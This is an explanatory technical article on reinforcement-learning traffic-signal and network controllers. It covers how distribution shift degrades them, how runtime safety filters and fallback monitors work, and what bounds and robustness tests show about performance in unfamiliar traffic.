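# Reinforcement-learning traffic controllers in conditions they were not trained on, and the runtime filters meant to keep them safe

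## What these controllers do and what a runtime filter is

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Over the past decade, researchers have applied the method to vehicle traffic on roads and data traffic on networks. Both require frequent small decisions, such as which direction gets the green light or how fast a server should send. The right decision depends on what everyone else is doing at that moment, so it is hard to specify with rules, but its results are comparatively easy to score.

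Engineers train these programs in simulators so that the programs don't make their early mistakes on public streets. Once in service, a program encounters traffic that the simulator did not contain. A runtime safety filter checks each action the program proposes while the system is running, and passes it, changes it or replaces it.

### Reinforcement learning at one junction

Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for a simulated copy of a junction in Lemgo, Germany. The lights there can show eight phases. Each phase is a fixed combination of signal colours, such as green for cars from the west and east and red for everyone else. One phase is red in every direction.

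At each time step the controller receives an observation, a short list of numbers that describes the junction. The most common item is the queue length in each lane, followed by the current phase and the number of vehicles, according to an earlier survey cited in *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to using such controllers on real streets. The controller then chooses an action. In Lemgo it selects the next phase, which may be the current one again. Other designs keep the order of phases fixed and adjust only how long each green lasts. The reward is a score for the result, most often based on queue lengths and sometimes on delay or waiting time. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

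"Over time" matters. Suppose that the reward is minus the number of queueing cars. Holding the present green scores −8 now and −12 at the next step, because the other road keeps filling. Switching scores −10 now, since a few seconds go to an all-red interval in which nobody moves, and then −4. A controller that looked one step ahead would hold. If the later step counts for nine-tenths of its value, holding comes to −18.8 and switching to −13.6, so switching is better. The nine-tenths is the discount factor, written γ, and the general form of the sum is the Q-value of taking action *a* in state *s*:

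Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum covers every possible next state s′ and weights the bracketed term by that state's probability P. The bracketed term is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in s′.

No one can write down P for a real junction, so the controller is trained in a simulator instead. Müller and Sabatelli used SUMO, which simulates each vehicle individually, with traffic measured during a typical afternoon rush hour. They tried three training algorithms and got the best results from proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Their policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each phase. As the simulator runs many stretches of traffic, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the network had estimated and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. PPO also restrains each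 update, because moving the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one further outside a narrow band around 1 does not improve the training objective.

Before a controller enters service, engineers normally freeze its network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The policy then always gives the same probabilities for the same observation, which makes testing easier. But it can't learn from new conditions, so a policy trained on one afternoon's traffic will apply what it learned then to a Sunday morning or a street with a burst water main.

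The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning does not account for distribution shift, which is a difference between training and deployment in demand, in how traffic responds, or in what the sensors report. According to Chen and colleagues, the mathematics assumes that the controller observes the full state, that a given action in a given state always leads to the next states with the same probabilities, and that rewards add up. Any of the three kinds of shift can break the first or second assumption.

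### What the policies control, and where they are in service

The same scheme fits a range of tasks once the observation, the action and the reward change.

| Field | Typical observation | What the policy sets | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Queues, current phase | Next phase or length of green | Short delays |
| Posted speed limits | Speed and density along a motorway | The limit on each roadside sign | Smoother flow |
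| Vehicle acceleration | Own speed, gap to the car ahead | Acceleration or braking | Smooth driving, less fuel |
| Sending rate (networks) | Recent delays and lost packets | How fast a sender transmits | High throughput, short delay |
| Video bitrate (networks) | Download speed, video already stored | Quality of the next few seconds | Sharp picture without stalls |
| Server choice (networks) | Load on each server | The server that gets the next job | Fast completion |

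Controllers that set posted speed limits have gone furthest on public roads, with the system on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. Vehicle controllers have reached large experiments. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports one that put 100 cars with trained controllers into rush-hour motorway traffic to reduce congestion and save fuel. Progress in data networks is harder to judge from outside because companies seldom publish which algorithm sets the bitrates on their production servers. Researchers have tested trained bitrate policies on real viewers, but much of the published work uses emulated links.

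Sources disagree about whether reinforcement-learning controllers have been deployed on real traffic signals. Müller and Sabatelli wrote in 2022 that none had. Chen and colleagues wrote the same that year, qualified by "to our knowledge", and *GuideLight* (2024) repeats the claim. Yet VivaCity, a British maker of traffic sensors, dates the first live use of its signal control system to early 2020, with Transport for Greater Manchester. The company's account in Highways News, *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, apparently from 2021, describes reinforcement learning in a simulation calibrated with sensor data, followed by control of real lights. By then a single trained policy had controlled five junctions on the Manchester–Salford border at once, and at another site the system was running from 7am to 7pm without constant human monitoring. The transport authority gave its own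 account of the trial in CiTTi Magazine's *Green means go*. The academic statements were therefore out of date when they appeared, unless "deployed" means something stricter than a trial on public streets.

It is less clear how well the system works. VivaCity reported early reductions in journey time of 30% on key routes. For a later pilot in Cambridge, its chief executive claimed only that journey times were similar to those under a recalibrated MOVA, a long-established British system for optimising single junctions. Connecting Cambridgeshire reports this pilot along with four years of trials at 15 Manchester junctions. The baseline probably explains part of the gap between the results. VivaCity estimates that SCOOT, the British system that coordinates groups of junctions, often loses up to 30% of its performance as its settings age, so a new controller may get credit for gains that recalibration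 would also have brought.

The best-documented case since 2022 is in China. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter language model, first to match human traffic experts' choices and then to keep queues and waits short in a simulator. The model serves ten junctions in a city they do not name. Unlike the Lemgo design, it does not control routine traffic live, because Zou and colleagues consider fully online control infeasible on public infrastructure for regulatory and safety reasons. Instead, a separate program forecasts the next day's flows, the model drafts a timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority review the plan before it takes effect. The model adjusts signals live only during incidents, under supervision.

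In a six-week test, manual control and the new system alternated weekly. The average queue in the evening peak was 34.5 under manual control and 31.3 under the new system, and daily staff time fell from over two hours to about half an hour. These figures come from the developers and cover roughly three weeks of weekday evenings for each method. They are better evidence about a planning tool with a human check than about an unattended policy.

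Many other systems are called "AI" without any evidence that they use reinforcement learning. Beijing is the prominent example. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes 19 junctions at which a large model analyses flows and queues and generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. A second system, from the navigation company Amap, covers nearly 100 junctions and suggests timings to the traffic police, according to Beijing Daily's *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026). Neither article mentions reinforcement learning, though it may have been used to train the models, as it was for *Traffic-R1*.

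The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller, in service since August 2025, that simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best of a set of allowable plans. This seems closer to repeated search than to a trained policy. The department's entry on *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) does concern deep reinforcement learning, but its saving of up to 19% in total travel time comes entirely from simulation.

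The documented signal deployments therefore come to a few dozen junctions at most, many of them trials. This may be partly because of what researchers have chosen to build. *GuideLight* notes that almost all the trained controllers can switch to any phase at any moment, whereas installed systems usually repeat a fixed order that drivers can follow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) notes that researchers usually compare their controllers with a fixed timing plan, although the prevailing practice is actuated control, in which fixed rules change the lights in response to detectors in the road.

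### Three kinds of requirement

People may mean different things when they ask whether a controller is safe, and a filter that ensures one kind of safety may not ensure the others.

An output constraint is a rule on the action itself. The standard example is that two conflicting directions must never have green together. A filter can check such a rule by looking at the proposed phase and, for rules about timing, at a clock and a record of recent phases. In Lemgo, for instance, one phase that lets pedestrians cross must last at least ten seconds before the next can begin. The check uses no traffic forecast, so unusual traffic does not make it less reliable.

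A state constraint is a rule about what happens in the world, such as that no collision occurs. Whether an action satisfies it depends on the situation. Gentle acceleration is harmless with 80 metres of clear road ahead but dangerous with eight, and more dangerous if the driver in front is about to brake. To enforce a state constraint, a filter therefore needs a model of how the world will respond, and that model may be wrong.

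A performance target is a desired result, such as short delays, rather than a hard rule. It can conflict directly with the constraints. For example, a controller that kept every light red would never show conflicting greens and would prevent most collisions inside the junction, but it would be useless because no traffic could pass.

Müller and Sabatelli state that the junction is guaranteed to be safe as long as the controller keeps to the permitted phases and transitions. Read strictly, this guarantee covers only the lights. A driver can still brake too late on a wet road, and a long queue can build up on a side street even when the controller obeys every rule about signal colours.

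### The control loop and the four kinds of filter

The parts run in a loop. Cameras, radar or sensors in the road detect vehicles, and a program converts the raw detections into the numbers that the policy takes as input. The policy proposes an action. The filter checks it and sends on either the original or a substitute, which a device carries out by changing the lights, the sign, the throttle or the sending rate. Traffic responds, and the sensors take a new reading. The filter may also act earlier, removing forbidden actions before the policy chooses, which engineers call action masking.

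Many filters rely on the same sensors as the policy, so a detector that misses a lane full of cars can cause both to make mistakes. When the filter substitutes an action, the substitute affects the traffic that follows, so a policy trained without the filter may face situations that were rare in its training. Engineers therefore track the override rate, the share of decisions in which the filter changed the policy's action. A low rate can mean either that the policy is good or that the filter is lax.

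An alarm alone does not count as a filter because it does not change the controller's action. VivaCity's system in Manchester, for example, alerts staff when performance drops, which is useful but leaves the action as it was. The expert review that Zou and colleagues describe can change the plan, but it happens before the plan takes effect and before anyone knows what traffic will actually arrive.

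Filters differ mainly in how they detect problems. The simplest check the controller's output against a fixed set of rules and block anything that breaks them. Their guarantee covers only the output, and it holds only if the rules are complete and the device carries out the commands it receives.

Filters based on prediction handle state constraints. They use a model of the traffic, or of the vehicle ahead, to predict where a proposed action would lead, and they reject the action if the prediction comes within a margin of a forbidden state. The margin is an extra distance or time that absorbs prediction errors. If real traffic departs from the model by more than the margin allows, the guarantee no longer holds. This is most likely in traffic unlike that seen in training.

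Another approach is to take control away from the policy instead of changing its individual actions. A monitor compares current conditions with those in training, or tracks the policy's performance, and switches to a fallback controller when conditions differ too much or performance is poor. The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers already trust, such as a fixed timing plan. This works only if the monitor detects the problem in time and the fallback can handle the conditions that the policy could not.

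In the remaining approach, engineers search in simulation for situations where the policy does badly, describe what those situations have in common, and turn the description into a rule that overrides the policy whenever a similar situation arises in service. These rules can catch mistakes that no one would have thought to forbid in advance, but they cover only the kinds of failure the search found.

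## How unseen traffic makes a trained policy fail

A frozen policy fails when the actions it learned in the simulator no longer suit the traffic it controls. Changes in demand, in how traffic responds to the controller, and in sensor readings enter the control loop at different points, but they can look alike in the policy's input.

### Where each shift enters the loop

New vehicles arrive between one decision and the next, and a concert or a closed road nearby changes how many come and from which direction. The controller does not cause this change, but arrivals help determine the next state, so they affect the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) in the formula for the Q-value. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* that this probability also depends on drivers' behaviour and the speed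 and acceleration of their vehicles. When any of these changes, the Q-values the policy learned go out of date.

After a shift in response, an action no longer has the effect it had in training. On an icy road, drivers leave longer gaps, so fewer cars get through in ten seconds of green. A lower speed limit slows traffic only to the extent that drivers obey it. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had to guess how many drivers would comply, and assumed 5% when training the Interstate 24 controllers. A cruise-control policy may end up behind a driver who brakes harder than any in its simulations. On data networks, a sending-rate policy trained on cables, where a lost packet usually means a full buffer, may slow down needlessly on a wireless link that loses packets to interference.

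In the third shift, the traffic stays the same but the data that reaches the policy changes. A camera misses cars in fog, or a detector fails and reports an empty lane. Better data also counts as a shift. The Interstate 24 simulator updated its sensor data every minute, while the sensors on the road report every 30 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection* (2021) says that most proposals for signal control make the unrealistic assumption that every vehicle is detected. Here P stays the same, but the policy acts on inaccurate information about the state.

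Statisticians distinguish covariate shift, in which inputs become more or less common but the right answer to each stays the same, from concept shift, in which the right answer changes. Taschin and colleagues give an example of concept shift for traffic signals, in which the observation is unchanged but traffic evolves quite differently over the next few minutes. More training data can fix covariate shift, at least in principle, but it can fix concept shift only if the observation also contains information that distinguishes the two situations. A rise in demand often causes both kinds of shift, because it fills the lanes and also changes how a given queue will develop.

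Researchers have studied some of the three shifts more than others. According to *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026), work on robust signal control has focused on sensor noise and disturbed state readings and neglected shifts in demand. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) likewise finds few tests of systematic changes in demand.

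### A junction with slightly too little green

Saturation flow is the rate at which queued vehicles pass through a green light. Suppose one approach to a junction has a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour and the policy gives it green 45% of the time. Its capacity is then 1,800 × 0.45 = 810 vehicles an hour. In training, 700 vehicles an hour arrived, so each green cleared the queue that had formed during the red.

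In service, 900 vehicles arrive each hour but only 810 can leave, so the queue grows by 30 vehicles every 20 minutes. A driver who joins after an hour, when the queue has grown by 90, needs 90/810 of an hour, or six minutes and 40 seconds, to reach the junction. Raising the green share slightly, to 50%, would increase capacity to exactly 900 vehicles an hour, provided traffic on the cross street can still clear with less green time.

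The policy may never receive the information it needs to make that change. Suppose a camera covers the first 200 metres of the approach, enough for about 30 queued cars. From the twentieth minute on, the reading stays at 30. The policy gets the same input whether 30 vehicles are waiting or 90, so it assigns the same probabilities to its actions in both cases. If queues of 30 in training were brief peaks that cleared after a green or two, it probably learned a mild response to them. The policy also loses feedback, because a longer green that cuts the real queue from 90 to 80 leaves the reading at 30.

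Many junctions have sensors that provide less information than a camera. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) explains that loop detectors, the wire coils under the road surface, register vehicles at only one point, so they show neither the full queue nor the demand on its way. The standard mathematics requires the current readings to determine the probabilities of the next readings, and loop-detector readings do not. The textbook solution is a policy that acts on the whole history of readings, or on a belief, meaning a probability for each possible true state. For example, a controller that had counted 900 vehicles in and 810 out could infer that 90 remained without observing them. But the review considers it impractical to optimise a policy over full histories. Counting errors also accumulate. If the upstream detector misses 2% of the 900 vehicles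 that arrive in an hour, the inferred queue is 18 cars too short.

The other shifts can produce the same reading. Suppose only 810 vehicles an hour arrive, equal to the old capacity, but heavy rain lowers the saturation flow to 1,600. Capacity falls to 720, and the queue again grows by 90 an hour. More green helps here too. But if a broken-down lorry blocks the junction exit, more green lets no vehicles through and takes time from the cross street. The camera reading is 30 in every case, so no policy that relies on this reading alone can respond correctly to all of them.

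### Compounding error

A queue of ninety cars is about 600 metres long. If the previous junction is 500 metres upstream, the queue blocks it, and cars there cannot move even on green. This does not happen when a policy is trained on a single junction. The policy's poor allocation of green time has helped create a state further from its training conditions, where its next choice is likely to be worse. Researchers call this compounding error.

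A failure at one junction can spread through a network, because traffic leaving that junction arrives at the next. Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, found that missing sensor data and a doubling of traffic each did more damage in a network of 30 junctions than in one of three. This is consistent with failures spreading but does not establish it, because they had trained the policy on the small network, so the large one was also new to it.

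The clearest mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a theorem by Ross and Bagnell. If the program errs in a fraction ε of its decisions in situations the expert encounters, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. One factor of T arises because an error can occur at any step, and the other because a single error may lead the program into unfamiliar situations where it does badly at every remaining step.

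A controller that decides every ten seconds makes 360 decisions an hour. With an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated errors would produce a total loss of 0.36 over the hour. The theorem's upper bound is 360² × 0.001, or about 130, out of a maximum of 360. At an error rate of one in a hundred, the formula gives 1,296, which exceeds that maximum, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) caps the bound at the number of steps. Ross and colleagues note that the quadratic growth does occur in some problems, so a better proof could not remove it.

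They also show when the total grows only linearly with T. If ε is the error rate in the states the copy itself visits, and the expert could recover from any one mistake while adding at most u to the total, the total is at most uTε. With u = 5, the bound for the hour above is 1.8. Whether a junction recovers depends on its spare capacity. At 700 vehicles an hour, it can serve 110 more an hour than arrive, so ten extra cars left over from a badly timed green clear in five and a half minutes. At 900 an hour with the same green share, they stay until demand falls. The shift in demand therefore makes mistakes more likely and makes their effects last longer.

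Unlike a policy trained by imitation, a reinforcement-learning policy practises in states that its own actions produced, including those that follow its mistakes. Its training therefore resembles the linear case as long as the road behaves like the simulator. The quadratic bound does not carry over as a theorem, but the mechanism behind it is still a risk. Ross and colleagues' remedy for imitation was to let the imitating policy act, ask the expert what to do in the states it reached, and retrain it on the answers. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes this as a standard method. On a public road, it would expose real drivers to the policy's mistakes.

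Forecast errors also compound, which matters for filters that look several steps ahead. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the error that builds up when a model takes its own last prediction as its next input. If the model is wrong by at most Δ in one step, and each step multiplies existing errors by at most K, the error after n steps is at most Δ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). For K = 0.9, this bound never exceeds 10Δ, but after 50 steps it reaches 50Δ for K = 1 and more than 1,100Δ for K = 1.1. Free-flowing traffic is probably like the K = 0.9 case, since small disturbances fade, while a queue that blocks other junctions is closer to K = 1.1.

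Kang (2022) explains in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* that checking at each step whether the current state resembles the training data is not enough, because some familiar states lead out of that data whatever the controller does next. In her example, a drone flies straight because the next metre is clear, and is then too close to a tree to turn. Similarly, a queue of 25 at a junction may be ordinary, but if demand on both roads together exceeds what the junction can pass, no sequence of greens will keep the queues within the range covered by the training data.

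### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma gives an upper limit on how much performance a policy can lose when the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. It comes from work by Kearns and Singh on how learning programs explore. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives both the usual version and a tighter one.

The lemma measures the difference between two sets of probabilities by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose that after a certain action the queue is short, medium or long with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the simulator, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the road. The L1 distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. Half of that, 0.1, is the probability that has moved between outcomes, in this case from a short queue to a long one.

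Now let the difference be at most ε in every state, let rewards lie between 0 and R, and run the same policy in both settings. Its values V (the expected discounted sums of rewards) then satisfy

|V(road) − V(simulator)| ≤ γεR / (2(1 − γ)²)

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the misplaced probability ε/2 moves from the best possible future, worth R/(1 − γ), to one worth nothing. Discounted by one step, the loss is γεR/(2(1 − γ)). The same error can recur at every later step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ). *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the lemma with the same constants.

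Most engineers would be satisfied with a shift of ε = 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the bound still allows the policy to lose 49.5R, about half of the maximum possible return of 100R.

Part of that is an artefact of the proof. Lobel and Parr observe that the usual argument lets the same probability go astray again and again, until more than all of it has been misplaced. They track instead how much the two sets of possible futures still overlap after each step, and obtain

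R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

| γ | ε | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.45R | 0.43R | 10R |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 49.5R | 33.1R | 100R |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 148.5R | 59.8R | 100R |

In the last row, the usual bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so it is useless. The bound in the first row is low because a low discount factor gives little weight to later harm. With a decision every ten seconds, γ = 0.9 gives an effective horizon of less than two minutes, but the queue in the example above takes an hour to build.

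No one can improve on the sharper bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In one environment, a good state gives a reward of R at every step forever. In the other, each step has a probability ε/2 of leading to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. For ε = 0.01, that is one chance in 200, which in traffic would be a small risk, at each decision, of a gridlock that never clears. An engineer could easily miss this risk, because 200 observed steps would have a better than one-in-three chance of containing no such transition.

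These figures compare one policy in two settings. An operator may care more about regret, the gap between the policy's performance on the road and that of the best possible policy there. Lobel and Parr show that, for a policy that is optimal in the simulator, the limit on regret is twice as large, or about 66R in the middle row.

Real gridlocks clear, and most shifts will cause far less loss than the bound allows. The lemma shows only that a small ε does not by itself rule out a large loss. How much a policy loses depends on which states and actions the simulator gets wrong. In the version proved in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the error for each state and action is weighted by how often the policy visits it under the true transition probabilities. A modest error about long queues can therefore cause a large loss if the road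 has long queues every evening, even if they were rare in the simulator. Even large errors do no harm if they concern states that never arise in service.

The lemma as stated does not cover sensor faults. It assumes that the policy takes the same action in the same true state in both settings, and a failed detector breaks that assumption even when the traffic has not changed.

### Measuring the distance between training and service

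Engineers rarely know the transition probabilities of a real road, so they compare observations instead. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) describes as the amount of probability that must be moved, weighted by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into the other. For a single quantity and two samples of equal size, *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) calculates it by sorting both samples, pairing values of the same rank, and averaging the absolute differences.

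Suppose that four queue readings from the simulator, in order of size, are 2, 4, 6 and 8 cars.

| Readings in service | Differences from the simulator | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 9, 11 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 cars |
| 2, 4, 6, 20 | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 3 cars |

Two samples of the same traffic rarely match exactly. *On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples* (2025) expresses the expected distance between samples in terms of the expected gaps between paired readings, which chance alone keeps above zero. A distance of three cars is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much ordinary days differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for Interstate 24 and found that simulated and real observations differed from each other more than observations within either set did.

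The table also shows why the distance may not predict how much worse the policy performs. Slightly longer greens may deal with three extra cars in every queue, while a single queue of 20 may block a side street. The distance also doesn't show whether traffic is heavier or lighter than in training. If the simulator had produced queues of 5, 7, 9 and 11 and the road 2, 4, 6 and 8, the distance would still be three cars, but the traffic would be lighter and the policy would probably cope.

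The distance does limit the loss under some conditions. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the returns in two settings differ by at most W × L/(1 − γ), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the states and actions that occur in each setting, and L is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. If the reward is minus the queue length, L is 1, and W = 3 means that the average queue is at most three cars longer. But a collision penalty jumps at the moment of contact, so L is very large, and a shift of a few centimetres in following distance can matter more than a large change in speed.

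The proof also requires the true states, but engineers have only observations. The 200-metre camera at the junction records 30 cars for both a sample of 30-car queues and a sample of 90-car queues, so the distance between the two sets of observations is zero even though the queues differ by 60 cars. A change in how drivers respond can also go unnoticed at first, because it changes what follows each reading before it changes how often each reading occurs.

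Checking each lane separately also misses changes in how queues occur together. Suppose that in training the north and east queues were 2 and 8, then 8 and 2. In service they are both 2, then both 8. Each lane has the same set of readings as before, so each distance is zero. But a policy that learned to favour the longer queue now has two long queues at once, a situation its training did not cover. Comparing the queues jointly would reveal the change, but the calculation is harder and usually needs more data.

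Other measures also miss some changes in traffic. Taschin and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of proportions, to compare each movement's share of the traffic, such as the share that turns left from the north. If every movement grows by 30%, the shares stay the same and the measure registers no shift. In two of their simulated scenarios, total volume rose by 30% while the shares stayed close to those in training, and a policy that had not adapted produced travel times 12% and 66% longer than one retrained for the scenario. Across their five scenarios, however, they report that performance generally worsened as the divergence increased. Anyone using this measure on a deployed controller would have to track total volume separately.

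## Signal controllers tested on other demand, and what broader training adds

Researchers also measure directly how much performance a policy loses, because the distance between two sets of observations does not determine that loss. They train the policy on one demand pattern, freeze it and run it on another. For traffic signals, they do this in simulators, usually with the same simulated drivers in training and testing. The results therefore apply to shifts in demand and provide little evidence about shifts in driver responses or sensor readings.

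### How much a policy loses on other demand

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* reports the mildest test, on a simulated junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road with demand based on real hourly counts. The phases follow a fixed order, and the policy sets each green to between 15 and 60 seconds. After training on weekday traffic, the policy ran without retraining on the same daily profile scaled up and down by 15%, and on the two weekend days. The delay below is the average number of seconds a vehicle stood still.

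| Demand | Learned policy | Actuated control | Fixed-time plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, as in training | 27.22 | 41.52 | 50.69 |
| Weekday, 15% less traffic | 26.31 | 35.75 | 43.34 |
| Weekday, 15% more traffic | 29.43 | 46.78 | 52.11 |
| Friday | 25.94 | 34.67 | 44.47 |
| Saturday | 26.61 | 40.19 | 48.56 |

With 15% more traffic, the learned policy's delay was 44% below that of the fixed-time plan and 37% below that of actuated control. But scaling every flow by the same factor preserves the daily pattern, and training on whole days already covers traffic from quiet nights to the evening peak. The extra 15% goes beyond that range only near the peaks. The junction also had spare capacity, since delay rose by only 3% even under the fixed-time plan, which cannot react to traffic. At the overloaded junction in the earlier example, delay would have kept growing for as long as the demand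 lasted. The weekend days have a different traffic pattern, but their peaks are lower. None of the tests included a crash, a failed sensor, bad weather or a special event.

The actuated baseline may also make the policy look better than it is. It sets the length of each green in proportion to the queue and gives the full 60 seconds only when 50 cars are waiting. Actuated signals on real streets usually extend or end a green as vehicles arrive.

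*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* used a stronger baseline and a larger shift in demand. The study trained a PPO policy in a simulation of an invented four-way junction, using a single origin–destination pattern, a table of how many vehicles an hour travel from each entrance to each exit. It re-optimised the baseline, an actuated controller, for every test pattern, so the baseline was tuned to traffic that the policy had not been trained on.

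On the training pattern, called A, the policy cut average delay by 27% for eastbound left turns and by 11% for eastbound through traffic. On pattern D, the least similar to A, its delays for both movements exceeded the baseline's. The paper plots the excess but gives no figure for it. The policy might have compared better with signals still set for pattern A. The researchers did not test prolonged overload. They kept demand between 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity because, in heavier traffic, both controllers run most greens to their maximum and behave much like a fixed-time plan.

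Taschin and colleagues found the worst losses in the two scenarios with 30% more traffic, described earlier. The other three scenarios changed the mix of movements. In two of them, an unadapted policy took 7% and 10% longer than a retrained one, and in the third it took 2% less time.

They also used counts from a junction in Orem, Utah, where the morning and midday peaks have nearly the same volume, 1,236 and 1,251 vehicles an hour, and the evening peak has 1,973. In the evening peak, average travel time was 102 seconds with a policy trained on morning traffic, against 87 with a retrained one. With a policy trained on midday traffic it was 85 seconds, against 89 with a retrained one. The way traffic divides among the junction's movements may explain the difference. The movement that is busiest in the evening has 489 vehicles an hour then, 288 at midday and 65 in the morning. But the results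 are noisy: the retrained policy's travel time for the midday peak was 82 seconds in one experiment and 62 in the other, a bigger gap than the 15 seconds lost in the evening.

Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, looked for a better way to predict such losses. Their distance builds on the GEH statistic, which traffic engineers use to compare hourly volumes. For two volumes M and C, the statistic is

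√( 2(M − C)² / (M + C) )

On this statistic, a rise from 700 to 900 vehicles an hour scores 7.1, and a rise from 100 to 300 scores 14.1. The statistic registers a uniform rise in traffic, which a comparison of shares would miss. Across 20 simulated scenarios, larger distances went with longer travel times and lower throughput under both an actuated controller and a learned policy. The distance explained the learned policy's results particularly well. This makes it useful for predicting poor performance, but it does not mean that the learned policy's performance fell more than the actuated controller's.

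### Training on several patterns

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of traffic. At the invented four-way junction, the researchers trained a second policy on patterns A, B and C together. It took about 1,250 simulated hours to stabilise, compared with 500 for the first policy, and did nearly as well on pattern A as the policy trained on A alone. On pattern D, it had shorter delays than actuated control for most movements, including the eastbound ones on which the first policy failed. It did slightly worse than actuated control on two left turns used by only 60 vehicles an hour each, which have little effect on the reward because it adds up delay over all vehicles.

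The researchers conclude that diverse training makes a policy robust even to highly dissimilar demand, but their measurements support a more modest conclusion. They used an index originally devised for comparing images to score how much two demand patterns differ, where 0 means identical.

| Test pattern | Dissimilarity to A | Dissimilarity to the nearest of A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
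| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Both policies similar, and ahead of actuated control on most movements |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Policy trained on three patterns ahead of the other on busy movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | Policy trained on A behind actuated control on eastbound traffic; the other ahead on most movements |

The extra training patterns helped on the test patterns they brought closer to the training set. They barely changed the distance to pattern E and made little difference to the result there. Every test pattern was within 0.35 of at least one pattern the second policy had trained on, so its performance at 0.6, the distance at which the first policy failed, is unknown. The second policy may have learned something general about junctions, or it may have done better only because the test patterns were closer to its training patterns.

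Broader training can also mean training on more road layouts. In 2023, Shi and colleagues presented RGLight, a controller trained on randomly generated networks of two to ten junctions. On a network it had not trained on, delay was 69% lower than under a fixed-time plan in normal traffic, but only 38% lower when demand doubled. A simpler learned controller, with an independent policy for each junction, had longer delays than the fixed-time plan at both levels of demand.

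MetaLight, a method from 2020, instead prepares a policy for quick retraining. During training, the program makes a few updates to the policy for each scenario, then shifts the starting weights so that the same few updates would give a better result. When traffic changes, engineers collect data on the new conditions and update the policy. In tests by Taschin and colleagues, this took about two minutes, compared with two hours to train a policy from scratch.

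After training on 25 variations of five demand patterns, MetaLight's quick method gave travel times 4% to 22% longer than those of a policy trained specifically for each test scenario. In one scenario, travel time was 245 seconds with an unadapted policy, 153 with MetaLight and 147 with full retraining. But in two others, MetaLight did worse than an unadapted policy, with travel times of 97 and 96 seconds compared with 85 and 83.

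Taschin and colleagues suspect that a few updates are not enough. Each update corrects the value of one state using the current estimate for the next, so a blocked exit three decisions ahead affects the present decision only after about three rounds of updates. But travel times improved only until they raised the number of updates to about three, and got worse beyond that.

### Training on the hardest patterns

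Training on a fixed list of traffic patterns normally gives each pattern the same weight, however badly the policy handles it. Distributionally robust training gives more weight to the patterns the policy handles worst. Ordinary training raises the policy's average expected return across the patterns, while robust training aims to raise its lowest expected return on any one of them.

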